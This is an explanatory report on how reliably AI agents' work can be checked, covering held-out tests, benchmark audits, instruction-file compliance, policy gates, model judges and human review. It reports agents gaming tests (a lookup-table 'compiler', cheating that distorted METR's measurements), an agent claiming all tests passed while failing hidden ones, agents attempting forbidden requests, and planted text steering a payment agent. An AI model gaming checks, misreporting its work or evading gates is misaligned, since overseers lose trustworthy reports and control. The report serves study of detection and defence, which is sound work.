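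In one clear case of gaming, the researchers asked for a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The agent instead wrote a program that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of these and none of the held-out tests. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The harness kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it replaced the compiler with the lookup program.

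Such cases were rare. The researchers inspected the programs and found that many more had features that worked separately but not together, or failed on unusual inputs. They write that the first kind of failure is unintentional and comes from building a program to satisfy one small test after another, which human programmers also do.

Some gap between the visible and held-out pass rates would appear even if an agent built every feature honestly. If each feature works 95% of the time and failures are independent, a program passes 95% of visible tests that each need one feature, but only about 81% of held-out tests that each need four, a gap of 14 points. This effect could explain the smaller gaps, but not the median gap of 55 points among the agents' C compilers.

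The researchers also tested the C compiler that Nicholas Carlini built with a team of agents. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of that gap came from faulty C programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The established test suite that guided its development contained only valid programs, so it didn't test whether the compiler rejected invalid ones. No one had gamed the tests, and the compiler handled over 97% of the valid combinations correctly.

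Someone deciding whether to accept a program needs to know about the gap whatever its cause, but the cause matters more when choosing a remedy. An agent that copies answers needs tests it can't read, while visible tests that combine features may work better for an agent that builds each feature in isolation.

Zhao and colleagues tried the second remedy, with mixed results. Adding combined tests to the visible suite reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on a database program. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points as the agent struggled to satisfy more demands at once. The gap hardly changed on several other programs. The database result rests on only 11 held-out tests, each worth about 9 points.

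Asking an agent to look for gaming in its own work has not reliably reduced it. In an earlier study reprinted with SpecBench, the same group had agents improve small programs for graphics processors. In 78.5% of cases, the program was faster when run alone but brought no improvement when used to train a model. The share fell to 59.1% when the agent reviewed its work after each apparent gain. On scheduling and packing problems, the same kind of review raised the equivalent figure from 44.1% to 64.8%. These figures also include some honest optimisations that did not carry over to real use.

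### How well three methods detect gaming

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) examines how often agents game tests and how easily others can tell. The researchers gave agents 154 hard programming problems in an environment where gaming was easy. The agents could read and change the visible tests, but the researchers withheld up to ten others per problem.

Of the 154 problems, 145 were clear and nine were ambiguous. The tests for those nine either accepted only one of several correct answers or contained a case that broke the problem's rules.

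| Agent and model | Gamed the tests, clear problems | Used a partial shortcut, clear problems | Gamed the tests, ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 20.7% | 3 of 9 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7% | 0% | 2 of 9 |

A partial shortcut is a method that works for many inputs but doesn't solve the whole problem. The researchers counted these separately because an agent may offer one as its best effort. Nine ambiguous problems are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the difference is large enough to suggest that unfair tests encourage gaming. Some of these tests were almost impossible to pass any other way.

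These models date from 2025. Gabor and colleagues also tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in the same harness. They found no clear overall trend in gaming over time, although it declined among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that newer models may solve these problems without gaming them but still game harder ones.

The researchers compared three ways of detecting gaming: held-out tests, a record of changes to the test files, and model judges. Fourteen solutions by the three commercial agents passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Of these, seven gamed the tests, three used a partial shortcut, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. A failed held-out test is therefore poor evidence of cheating but better evidence of defective work, since all four honest attempts also needed fixing.

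Held-out tests also let some defective work through. Three of Claude Code's partial shortcuts passed both sets of tests. Using more tests reduces this risk. If a fault affects one invoice in twenty, ten randomly chosen held-out invoices will miss it about 60% of the time. A firm would need 59 invoices to reduce that chance to 5%.

Checking for changes to the test files caught very little of the gaming on clear problems, because most of it didn't involve changing those files. The check mainly flagged correct solutions where Gemini had deleted the test script after passing, apparently to tidy up. It is still easy to run, and an unexpected change to a test is worth reviewing even if the work turns out to be sound.

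Model judges did best. In 308 solutions by Codex and Claude Code, the researchers counted 12 cases that a judge should have caught. As a judge, GPT-5 missed 2 of them and wrongly flagged 3 other solutions. Four of these five errors involved ambiguous problems, where people could also disagree about what counts as gaming. The researchers did not read every solution that no method had flagged, so GPT-5 may have missed more. They add that others have had less success with model judges, and that gaming is probably easier to spot in a short contest solution than in a large program.

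Held-out tests are useful only while they stay hidden. If a team tells the agent about each hidden test it fails, the agent starts working towards those tests too, and the team needs new ones. A firm with a year of old invoices could let its agent practise on most of them and keep the rest for a final check, in a folder the agent can't open. No experiment in this section has measured how well this works outside programming.

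### Tests that reject sound work

The experiments with SWE-bench Verified rely on its hidden tests to pass correct solutions and fail incorrect ones. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), experienced software engineers checked 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

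Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details the task did not mention. For example, one task asked for a change to the diagrams a program draws, but its tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`. An agent that solved the problem without using that name failed before the tests examined its work. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features the task did not request. One task described a single fault, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

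The figure of 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI examined, which it chose because its model often failed them. It represents about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set of 500. This is still a lot, given that three experts had reviewed every task before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

The flaws also affect the earlier experiments. A correct fix that breaks an unstated rule counts as a failure with or without extra tests, which leaves less room for any method to show an improvement. Models may also have seen the published solutions during training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, it recalled a detail from the project's release notes that the task had not given. GPT-5.2 also solved 71.8% of the tasks while hardly ever writing a test file. An agent that remembers a fix has less need to test it, though nobody has measured how much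 this contributed to GPT-5.2's score.

In February, OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. In July, it withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents then investigated the flagged tasks under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers independently reviewed each one.

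| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks examined closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 flagged by a filter |
| Flawed tasks found | About 82 | 200 (agents and researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the whole set | 16% | 27% or 34% |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are faulty. As in the first audit, some tests were too strict, and some tasks left out requirements that the tests enforced. Other tasks misled the agent about what to do. The second audit also reported tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers found such tests in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents and researcher found them in 4.1%.

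The best model's score on this set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the set. It may have guessed or remembered the unstated details, or benefited from weak tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the set from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

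OpenAI sells some of the models that these tests measure, so it has an interest in how people read the scores. But anyone can check the worked examples it published for the first audit, and its main explanation is plausible. The tests came from real projects, where a programmer had written them to confirm one particular change, not to judge every other way of solving the problem.

Old tests reused to check an agent can also require details that the instructions never mention. A test from the invoice program, for example, might require a function called `add_vat`. Correct work that used another name would fail, and a correction loop would keep sending it back. Before using such tests, someone can check that the instructions state each requirement. It also helps to run the tests on a second correct solution, written by someone who has not seen them. If that solution fails, the tests or the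 instructions need changing.

Even a fair and complete set of tests covers only part of what a project needs. The project's maintainers may still reject a fix that passes, for instance because it is hard to read.

### How to score a gamed test

When researchers find that an agent gamed a test, they have to decide how to count the result. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the measurement depended largely on this decision.

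METR gives a model more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. From the results it estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. Gabor and colleagues report that an earlier METR study found cheating in only 18 of 789 runs with GPT-5.

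R&D World reports the three estimates that METR obtained:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, even though both are based on the same attempts by the same model. Counting an attempt that involved cheating as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that leaving these attempts out removed data from some of the most informative tasks. That is why the interval around the middle estimate is so wide.

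METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The highest is well beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication because it had shared confidential information for the evaluation.

A firm that tests an agent on 50 old invoices may face the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose the agent enters 40 correctly but copies 6 of those answers from last year's ledger, which someone had left in the folder. It scores 80% if the copied entries count as successes, 68% if they count as failures, and 77% if the firm excludes those six invoices. The firm should settle the rule before the trial, when nobody yet knows which one would favour the agent.

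## Written instructions, enforced rules and model judges compared

Many rules for agents exist only as sentences in an instruction file, and nothing forces the agent to follow them. Richardson's agent often skipped items on its checklist, so he moved most of them into a script. Research from late 2026 measures how common this problem is and tests two alternatives: programs that enforce a rule, and models that judge whether the agent followed it.

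### How often agents follow instruction files

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, measured compliance in ordinary projects by examining 6,541 commits that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex had made in 268 public repositories. They used a model to extract instructions from 621 versions of the projects' instruction files, and kept those that would leave visible evidence in the changed files. This excluded instructions such as "Run the linter", because the files don't show whether the agent did it. Another model then wrote a script to check each remaining instruction. The researchers could test 2,053 of the 14,902 extracted instructions (about 14%) against at least one relevant commit.

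On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but few instructions were close to that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time, 37.3% never and the other 8.3% sometimes.

Small samples explain part of this split. The median instruction had three relevant commits, and about a quarter had only one, so the compliance rate for those could only be 0% or 100%. Even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, agents followed 86.2% either always or never.

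Errors in the scripts are a more serious weakness. Voria and colleagues inspected 94 scripts by hand and found that 27 did not test what the instruction required. The most common mistake was to treat an example as a requirement. If a file recommended descriptive names "such as `invoice_total`", a script might demand that exact name. This mistake may explain some of the rules that agents supposedly never followed. Other scripts were too lenient and passed a commit unless they found a violation. The first kind of error lowers measured compliance and the second raises it, and the researchers could not calculate the net effect. They also did not compare the results with those of agents working without each instruction, so some of the compliance may reflect what the agents would have done anyway.

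Agents followed instructions about the details of the code more often than instructions about testing (63.6% against 49.2%). Copilot followed instructions more often on average than Claude Code (66.0% against 52.2%), but the agents worked on different projects under different instructions, so this doesn't show that Copilot is better at following instructions.

Voria and colleagues point out that a team that checks a few rules learns little about the others. But if an agent follows most rules either always or never, the team may not need many commits to identify the ones the agent ignores. The team can then reword those rules or enforce them with a program.

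### Whether wording helps

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of rewording a rule. They added one rule to the end of the instruction file in each of 86 programming tasks. The rule required the agent to put a particular comment directly below the first line of every Python function it added or changed.

The researchers worded the rule in four ways: a direct instruction, the same instruction with a reason, a condition ("If you add or modify a Python function...") and a prohibition ("Never..."). Each agent attempted each task three times with each wording. A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent added or changed included the comment.

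| Harness and model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Wording made a significant difference in each of the first three rows, with the conditional version doing worse than both the direct instruction and the instruction with a reason. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that agents overlook a conditional rule more easily because they first have to decide whether it applies, though they did not test this. Adding a reason helped gpt-oss-120b, hurt Claude Sonnet 5 and made no clear difference to Claude Opus 5. A team that uses several agents therefore can't assume that one wording will suit them all.

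The researchers wrote only one sentence in each style, so a difference in results may come from the specific sentence rather than the style. The rule was also unusual because the comment had no effect on how the program ran. Agents might follow a rule about security or tests more reliably.

Even the best agent with the best wording broke the rule in more than a fifth of sessions. Because the rule is so exact, a short script could find every changed function without the comment and return the list to the agent, which would help more than further rewording.

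### A rules file compared with a gate

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), independent researcher Sandeep Dhuri set out to compare a rules file with a gate. Dhuri deposited the hypotheses and analysis code the day before the main run, so nobody could adjust them to fit the results. Four coding agents worked on small software projects with no rules file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of the same length. One agent attempted all 20 projects and the others attempted about 12.

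In a separate set of projects, three of the agents encountered boundaries they were not supposed to cross, such as a service that refused their request. For some runs, Dhuri placed a program in front of the service to block and record forbidden requests. The agents' usual permission prompts were off throughout.

In 90 steps behind this gate, agents tried to cross a boundary five times, three times without the rules file and twice with it. One agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, made all five attempts, and the gate blocked them all. The counts are much too small to show whether the file made a difference.

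Dhuri's experiment can't show whether a rules file restrains an agent when no gate is present, because an error in the run script left the gate active at three of the four boundaries in every run with the rules file and every run with no file. Only the runs with the neutral file had no gate at those boundaries. The fourth boundary had no gate, and agents crossed it in none of the 15 runs with the rules file and none of the 15 with no file.

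Dhuri reports the error and concludes that the file "acted as advice". The conclusion is plausible, but the commits that Voria and colleagues examined support it better than this experiment does.

The rules file had one large, harmful effect on the ordinary tasks. One rule required the agent to do exactly what the task asked, but another required it to add idempotency keys (labels that stop a system from processing the same request twice), which the tasks had not asked for. Three agents followed the task, but Codex added the keys, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. The tests it had written did pass, but it passed fewer than half of the hidden tests.

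All 11 steps came from four projects, and Dhuri ran each combination only once. The hidden tests also followed Dhuri's view of which rule should take priority, so someone with a different view might have scored Codex more favourably. Still, the result shows that an agent can do worse because it follows a rule. An accounting firm could create the same problem by telling an agent to post every invoice on the day it arrives and also to hold any invoice without a purchase order. Someone should read new rules alongside the old ones and say which takes priority.

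### Checks before an action takes effect

A gate can also examine an action before the agent carries it out. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) distinguishes two ways an action can go wrong. In a clean failure, the action has no effect and the agent receives an error, so it can try again. In a silent failure, the action takes effect in the wrong place or in the wrong way, without an error.

Althoubi first tested checks on shell commands, the typed commands that run programs such as grep. The benchmark contained 9,930 commands for 482 programs. Of these, 1,986 were valid, and the rest had one of four planted faults: a program that did not exist, broken syntax, or an invalid option in either its long or short form. (In the earlier grep command, `-r` and `-n` are short options.)

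| What the check tests | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| The program exists and the syntax is sound | 50.0% | 0% |
| The same, and the program's help text lists every option | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, but the check lets one ambiguous kind of option through | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The first two checks raised no false alarms because they test exactly what makes such a command invalid. All 198 false alarms came from the option check, which failed to find some valid options in the programs' help text. The benchmark couldn't reveal errors that the apparently better version in the last row might miss, because none of the planted faults used the kind of option that this version lets through.

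### The cost of a 10% false-alarm rate

Four out of five commands in the benchmark were invalid, whereas a working agent probably writes mostly valid ones. The same check then produces a very different mix of rejections. For 1,000 commands, the third check in the table would give these results:

| Invalid commands among 1,000 | Correct rejections | False rejections | Share of rejections that are false |
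|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 766 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 200 | 192 | 80 | 29% |
| 20 | 19 | 98 | 84% |

If only 2% of the commands are invalid, the agent receives about five false rejections for every correct one. Each false rejection wastes at least one step, and the agent may replace a good command with a worse one. An agent that learns to expect false alarms may also start looking for ways around the check.

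A job with 50 valid commands would have five false rejections on average, though they would not be evenly spread. The 198 false alarms involved 95 of the 482 programs, so an agent that relies on one of those programs could have valid commands rejected repeatedly.

Althoubi proposes letting the exact checks block a command while the option check only warns the agent. The agent can then reconsider a suspicious option and continue if the option is correct. This arrangement blocks half of the planted faults and none of the valid commands in the benchmark.

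The 95.8% figure may also overstate the benefit of checking shell commands. A program often rejects an option it doesn't recognise, and the agent can read the error and correct the command without any extra check. All 42 commands that Althoubi tried from a real model were valid, but 42 is too few to estimate how often agents make such mistakes.

### Edits in the wrong place

Silent failures were much more common with changes to code. Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files and compared several ways of specifying where each change goes, such as giving line numbers, naming a function, or quoting the text to replace.

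If an agent plans to replace lines 40 to 52 but someone first adds a line near the top of the file, every later line moves down by one and the edit overwrites the wrong text. In the experiment, a one-line shift caused edits that used line numbers to corrupt 99.1% of the files without raising an error. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one in 12.7% of cases even when nothing had moved, because some files contained two functions with the same name.

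Edits that quoted the exact text never changed the wrong place, as long as the program rejected any quote that matched more than one passage. But when Althoubi altered the files, for example by changing the indentation, only 17.6% of these edits succeeded. Approximate matching raised this to 97.7%, but the other 2.3% changed the wrong place without reporting an error. For edits with more than one part, the rate of these silent errors rose to 39%.

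A stricter version accepted an approximate match only if it was very close and clearly better than the next candidate. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but applied only 51% of single edits to altered files. The agent would have to read the file again and retry the rest, which takes more time but does not damage the file.

The same mistake could happen in an office. An agent that approves "row 12" of a payment list will approve the wrong payment if someone sorts the list first. If the agent has to give the invoice number, supplier and amount, a program can confirm all three before any money moves.

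These checks show only that a program can carry out the action as written. A valid command can delete the wrong file, and a payment can match its invoice even though the firm never received the goods.

### Turning a written policy into gates

Many organisations already have rules about which actions are allowed, but they have written them for people. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a system that converts such a policy into gates on an agent's tool calls:

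1. A program divides the policy into clauses.
2. A model suggests rules for the clauses, using a fixed list of conditions that a program can test. It repeats this five times.
3. A program checks whether each suggested rule can work with the available tools, and repairs or rejects those that can't.
4. The system keeps the rules that a majority of the five attempts support, and records the clause behind each one.

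For example, the clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights when the booking is in basic economy. When the agent calls that tool, the gate either allows the call or returns an error that identifies the clause. The gate relies only on tool results and the customer's own messages, so an agent can't bypass it by claiming that the customer has agreed. It uses no model at this stage and makes each decision in microseconds.

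The third step is necessary because models often suggest rules that can't work. The model turned a clause about authenticating customers before any other action into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. This included the two tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have continued. For the airline policy, 29 of the 79 suggested rules (37%) had structural faults. In a separate trial without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules could not work.

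Other rules run as programs but reverse the policy. One clause required staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The resulting rule instead blocked payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues found this by replaying the rule over recorded conversations. It would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations where the agent had completed its task. A firm with logs of past work could test a new rule the same way before enforcing it.

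### The gate against a model verifier

Yu and colleagues tested the finished gates on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, using an agent built on an open model with 26 billion parameters. Without a gate, 66.3% of the agent's attempted changes to airline bookings broke at least one rule on a separate, human-written list, compared with 2.6% with the gate. The agent also made only a third as many changes with the gate, because the gate refused so many. In retail tasks, the violation rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, with no significant change in the share of tasks completed.

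They also compared the gate with a model verifier that read the whole conversation before each change and decided whether to allow it. The strictest measure was the share of 50 airline tasks that the agent completed on all five attempts.

| Control | Completed on all five attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 20.0% |
| Gate from the written policy | 32.0% |
| Verifier with a local model | 16.0% |
| Verifier with another model | 38.0% |

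The gate's lead over the local verifier (32.0% against 16.0%) is statistically significant. The other verifier scored higher than the gate, but not significantly. The gate's lead over no control is also not significant on this measure, although the gate did significantly better when the measure required two, three or four successes in a row. The comparison shows how much a verifier depends on its model, but not that fixed rules generally lead to better work than model judges.

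The gate was faster. A simulated conversation took 21.3 seconds on average with the gate and 37.1 seconds with the stronger verifier, which made 347 extra model calls over 250 conversations.

### Sound actions that the gate refused

The rule about basic economy also blocked some customers from upgrading their cabin while keeping the same flights, which the airline's policy allows. The separate list of rules contained the same mistake, so comparing it with the gate did not reveal the problem. The list agreed with all 228 refusals that the gate would have made in the airline conversations without a gate. The researchers found the mistake when they asked a model judge to review a sample of the refusals and then checked its objections against the records.

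In a banking test, a payment rule caused a different problem. Planted text was meant to persuade the agent to send money to an attacker, and the rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or had paid before. With the gate in place, the share of successful attacks fell from 46.5% to zero. But the rule also blocked payment of a genuine bill, because the account number appeared only on the bill. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks this could be chance. In another part of the benchmark, the gate reduced task completion by as much as 76 percentage points.

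An invoice agent would have the same problem with every new supplier. Instead of refusing these payments, the gate could hold them for a person to approve. This takes staff time, but it lets the firm pay new suppliers without allowing the agent to pay any account printed on an invoice.

### Where model judges go wrong

Yu and colleagues also used a model judge to test their rule-based checker. They selected 160 of the agent's changes, including many that the checker had marked as violations, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge them under the same clauses. Its verdicts differed from the checker's on 77 of the changes.

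In 30 of these cases, the judge made a factual error. For example, it decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier was outside a 24-hour cancellation window. In 43 cases, the judge and the checker applied the policy differently, often on whether a single "yes" from the customer could cover several changes. The checker had missed a real violation in three cases, and one case remained unresolved. The judge was a 2025 model, and a newer one might make fewer factual errors, but a program should still do the date arithmetic.

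Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, gives a longer account of such problems. It draws on several months of running systems for contract analysis, compliance review and assessing code. In these systems, one model repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions and kept the versions that scored better, often according to a model judge. Wahi lists eleven ways in which the scores went wrong, four of them in the judge itself:

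| Weakness | Example |
|---|---|
| Leniency | The judge gave 4 out of 5 to a tidy program that would run out of memory under heavy use; an expert gave it 1 |
| Wrong priorities | An agent flagged an illegal 36-month term, but the judge failed it for overlooking a stray semicolon |
| Rigidity | The judge failed a correct explanation because it lacked an expected phrase |
| Score before reasons | The judge chose a number first and then wrote a justification for it |

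The judge was sometimes lenient even when it had detected the faulty behavior. One program discarded every error without reporting it, and the judge described this and praised it as defensive programming.

Wahi revised the code judge's scoring guide over four rounds without improving the judge. Asking the judge for its reasons before its score, with no other change to the guide, raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%. This change is easy to try, but the evidence for it is weak. The gain is five of 54 sets of code, each judged once, and a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

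A model judge is also easier to satisfy than a person if an agent can learn what it tends to pass. In one compliance task, the system gamed the test by adding terms that the judge tended to pass to the explanations. The share that passed then rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding defects.

Some of the eleven failures came from deterministic code rather than models. In one case, a program gave a default score of 3 whenever it couldn't read the judge's answer. A faulty set of instructions then made every answer unreadable, and the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 was closer to the typical human score. In another, a fixed rule required quotations to share at least half their words with a reference passage, so it consistently rejected correct quotations that left out routine wording.

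### When a program and a judge disagree

Wahi's main remedy is to let a mechanical rejection override a model's approval, never the reverse. Each proposed change to the instructions must first pass a few exact tests, such as a limit on the number of edits and a check that the new instructions still ask for the required output format. A model then reviews the change. If the model approves, the system applies the change, reruns the evaluation, and undoes the change if the score has fallen.

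Over about 50 rounds, these controls rejected or reversed 13 changes. The system caught the largest group, six changes, only when it measured the result. These had passed the mechanical checks and the model's review but lowered the score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

Letting exact rules make the final decision works well when a rejection is certain to be right. A quotation that does not exist should fail however persuasive the memo is. But some of Wahi's mechanical rejections were mistaken. The instructions allowed the model proposing changes to add up to three examples, but the checking program accepted only one. It therefore rejected changes that followed the instructions, and the reviewing model could not overrule it. The gate that refused cabin upgrades had the same kind of fault. A person needs to review mechanical rejections from time to time and correct any faulty rules.

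Wahi marks three of the eleven failures as open, including wrong priorities and rigidity about wording. Leniency has only a partial remedy, whose effect nobody has measured. The reviewing model can make the same mistakes as any other judge, and the system allows up to three attempts to pass its review, so the version it accepts may suit the reviewer better than the task. The mechanical scan for forbidden instructions finds only listed phrasings. Because the systems are private, other researchers can't repeat the work.

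### Learning checks from labelled work

A team can learn checks from work that people have already marked as good or bad, instead of writing rules by hand or deriving them from a policy. AutoPyVerifier does this, and EvalGen used people's marks to choose between possible checks. For example, a few hundred labelled invoice entries might yield the rule that the total must equal the net amount plus the tax. If the learned check is a program, an accountant or programmer can read it before the firm relies on it.

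A learned check can only be as good as its labels. In one of Wahi's systems, a faulty import program labelled some contract clauses as compliant when the reviewers had said they were not. An agent lost marks for correctly pointing out that one agreement lacked required tax clauses, so the system deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's instructions. A method that learned checks from those labels could make the same mistake.

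A check tuned on a small sample can fit that sample too closely. Wahi tuned a judge on 15 sets of code until it matched 80% of their reference scores, but it matched only 51.9% on all 54 sets. A team should therefore set aside some labelled work before tuning and test the finished check on it.

### What model judges can assess

The main argument for model judges is that much professional work depends on meaning, which fixed rules can't assess. Despite the paper's title, Wahi considers judges the only practical way to assess meaning on a large scale, and so kept one in the system. Suppose a new instruction limits contract terms to 12 months. The limit will probably apply to the next contract if it comes from a professional standard, but it may not if a model inferred it from three failed test cases. The wording could be identical in both cases, so a program that reads only the instruction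 can't tell them apart. A model judge that also sees the evidence behind the rule might be able to.

The memo on the supply contract needs the same kind of assessment. The text search passed its quotation but could not test the claim about damages. A model that reads the clause and the claim together might detect that the clause doesn't support the claim, though it will miss some unsupported claims and flag some sound ones. A firm could use a program to reject missing quotations and a model judge to flag doubtful claims for a lawyer to read.

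Before relying on the judge, the lawyer should mark a set of claims without seeing its verdicts, then count the judge's false acceptances and false alarms separately, because overall agreement can be misleading. If 95 of 100 claims are sound, a judge that approves everything will agree with the lawyer 95% of the time but catch none of the five unsound claims.

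## Field studies of human review

Work that passes every automatic check can still be wrong in ways that only a person is likely to notice. A reviewer has to judge whether the agent solved the right problem, whether the evidence supports its claims, and whether the result fits its setting. The agent that changed the wrong part of a web page had solved the wrong problem, and the memo that cited a notice clause to justify damages lacked evidence for its claim. A fix that duplicates code the project already has, or a memo too technical for the client, can be correct but badly suited to its setting.

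### Would maintainers accept code that passes?

In March, METR (2026) published a study of how often this kind of review changes the verdict on tested code. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes that agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The tasks came from three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest), and the changes came from five models, the latest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main comparison covered changes that had passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

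The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. They either accepted the change or requested revisions and gave a reason. To see how consistent such decisions are, METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

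On this adjusted scale, the models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

The maintainers chose between three main reasons for a rejection:

- The change did not fix the reported problem, or had bugs of its own.
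- It broke other code.
- Its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards.

In the first two kinds of rejection, the tests wrongly passed the change, while a change rejected for poor quality may still work. The mix of these rejections varied by model. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than Anthropic's models, and the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

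The comparison disadvantages the agents because each had a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR thinks better prompts or feedback could solve many of the problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. It also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit found that some of those tests are faulty, so the true gap may be smaller. METR checked this on 27 tasks and found one where a valid change had failed the tests.

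The result also depends heavily on a few people's standards. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, and one maintainer reviewed all the pytest changes. The study includes no models released in the past year, and newer ones may do better.

### How much of the work a person sees

The maintainers read every change put in front of them, which is only one way to organise human review. An accounting firm whose agent enters and pays invoices could choose between four:

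| Form of review | What the accountant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Confirms every payment before the agent makes it | Many interruptions, often with little context |
| Review every output | Compares every finished entry with its invoice | The work grows with the agent's output |
| Sample outputs | Checks a random selection each week | Most defective entries go through |
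| Check flagged cases | Reads only entries that a program or model judge marked as doubtful | Errors that raise no flag go through |

A reviewer who approves an agent's actions can prevent irreversible harm, such as a payment to a fraudster, but sees one step at a time and may not notice that the whole task has gone wrong. Reviewing finished outputs gives a better view of the result. In some professions, whoever signs the work has a duty to verify it, so reading a sample may not be enough.

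Human reviewers can be allowed to edit an agent's proposed action as well as approve or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask the user to confirm an action or hand control back so that a person can change the details or add information first. With the second option, an accountant could correct the payee without having to refuse the payment and start again.

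### What a sample of 20 can show

Suppose 5% of the agent's entries are defective and the accountant checks 20 at random. Each entry has a 95% chance of being sound, so the chance that all 20 are sound is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

Chance of at least one defect in the sample = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The accountant would therefore find no defects in about one sample in three. A sample with no defects is weak evidence of the true rate. If 14% of the entries were defective, a sample of 20 would still contain no defects about 5% of the time.

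The calculation also assumes that the accountant recognises every defect. If she recognises only 70% of them, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 51%.

Sampling estimates how often the agent makes mistakes, but it leaves most of them uncorrected. In a batch of 1,000 entries with 50 defects, a sample of 20 contains one defect on average and leaves the other 49 in the ledger. The firm has to decide beforehand what to do when it finds a defect, such as checking the whole batch. It may also want to review every payment above a certain amount, because a random sample will probably miss a rare but very expensive mistake.

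### Human review in production

Teams that run agents use human review more than any other method, according to the best-known survey. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They focused on 86 systems in use or in a pilot, in fields including finance, technology and corporate services.

| Method of evaluation | Share of teams that use it |
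|---|---|
| People check outputs | 74% |
| Model judge | 52% |
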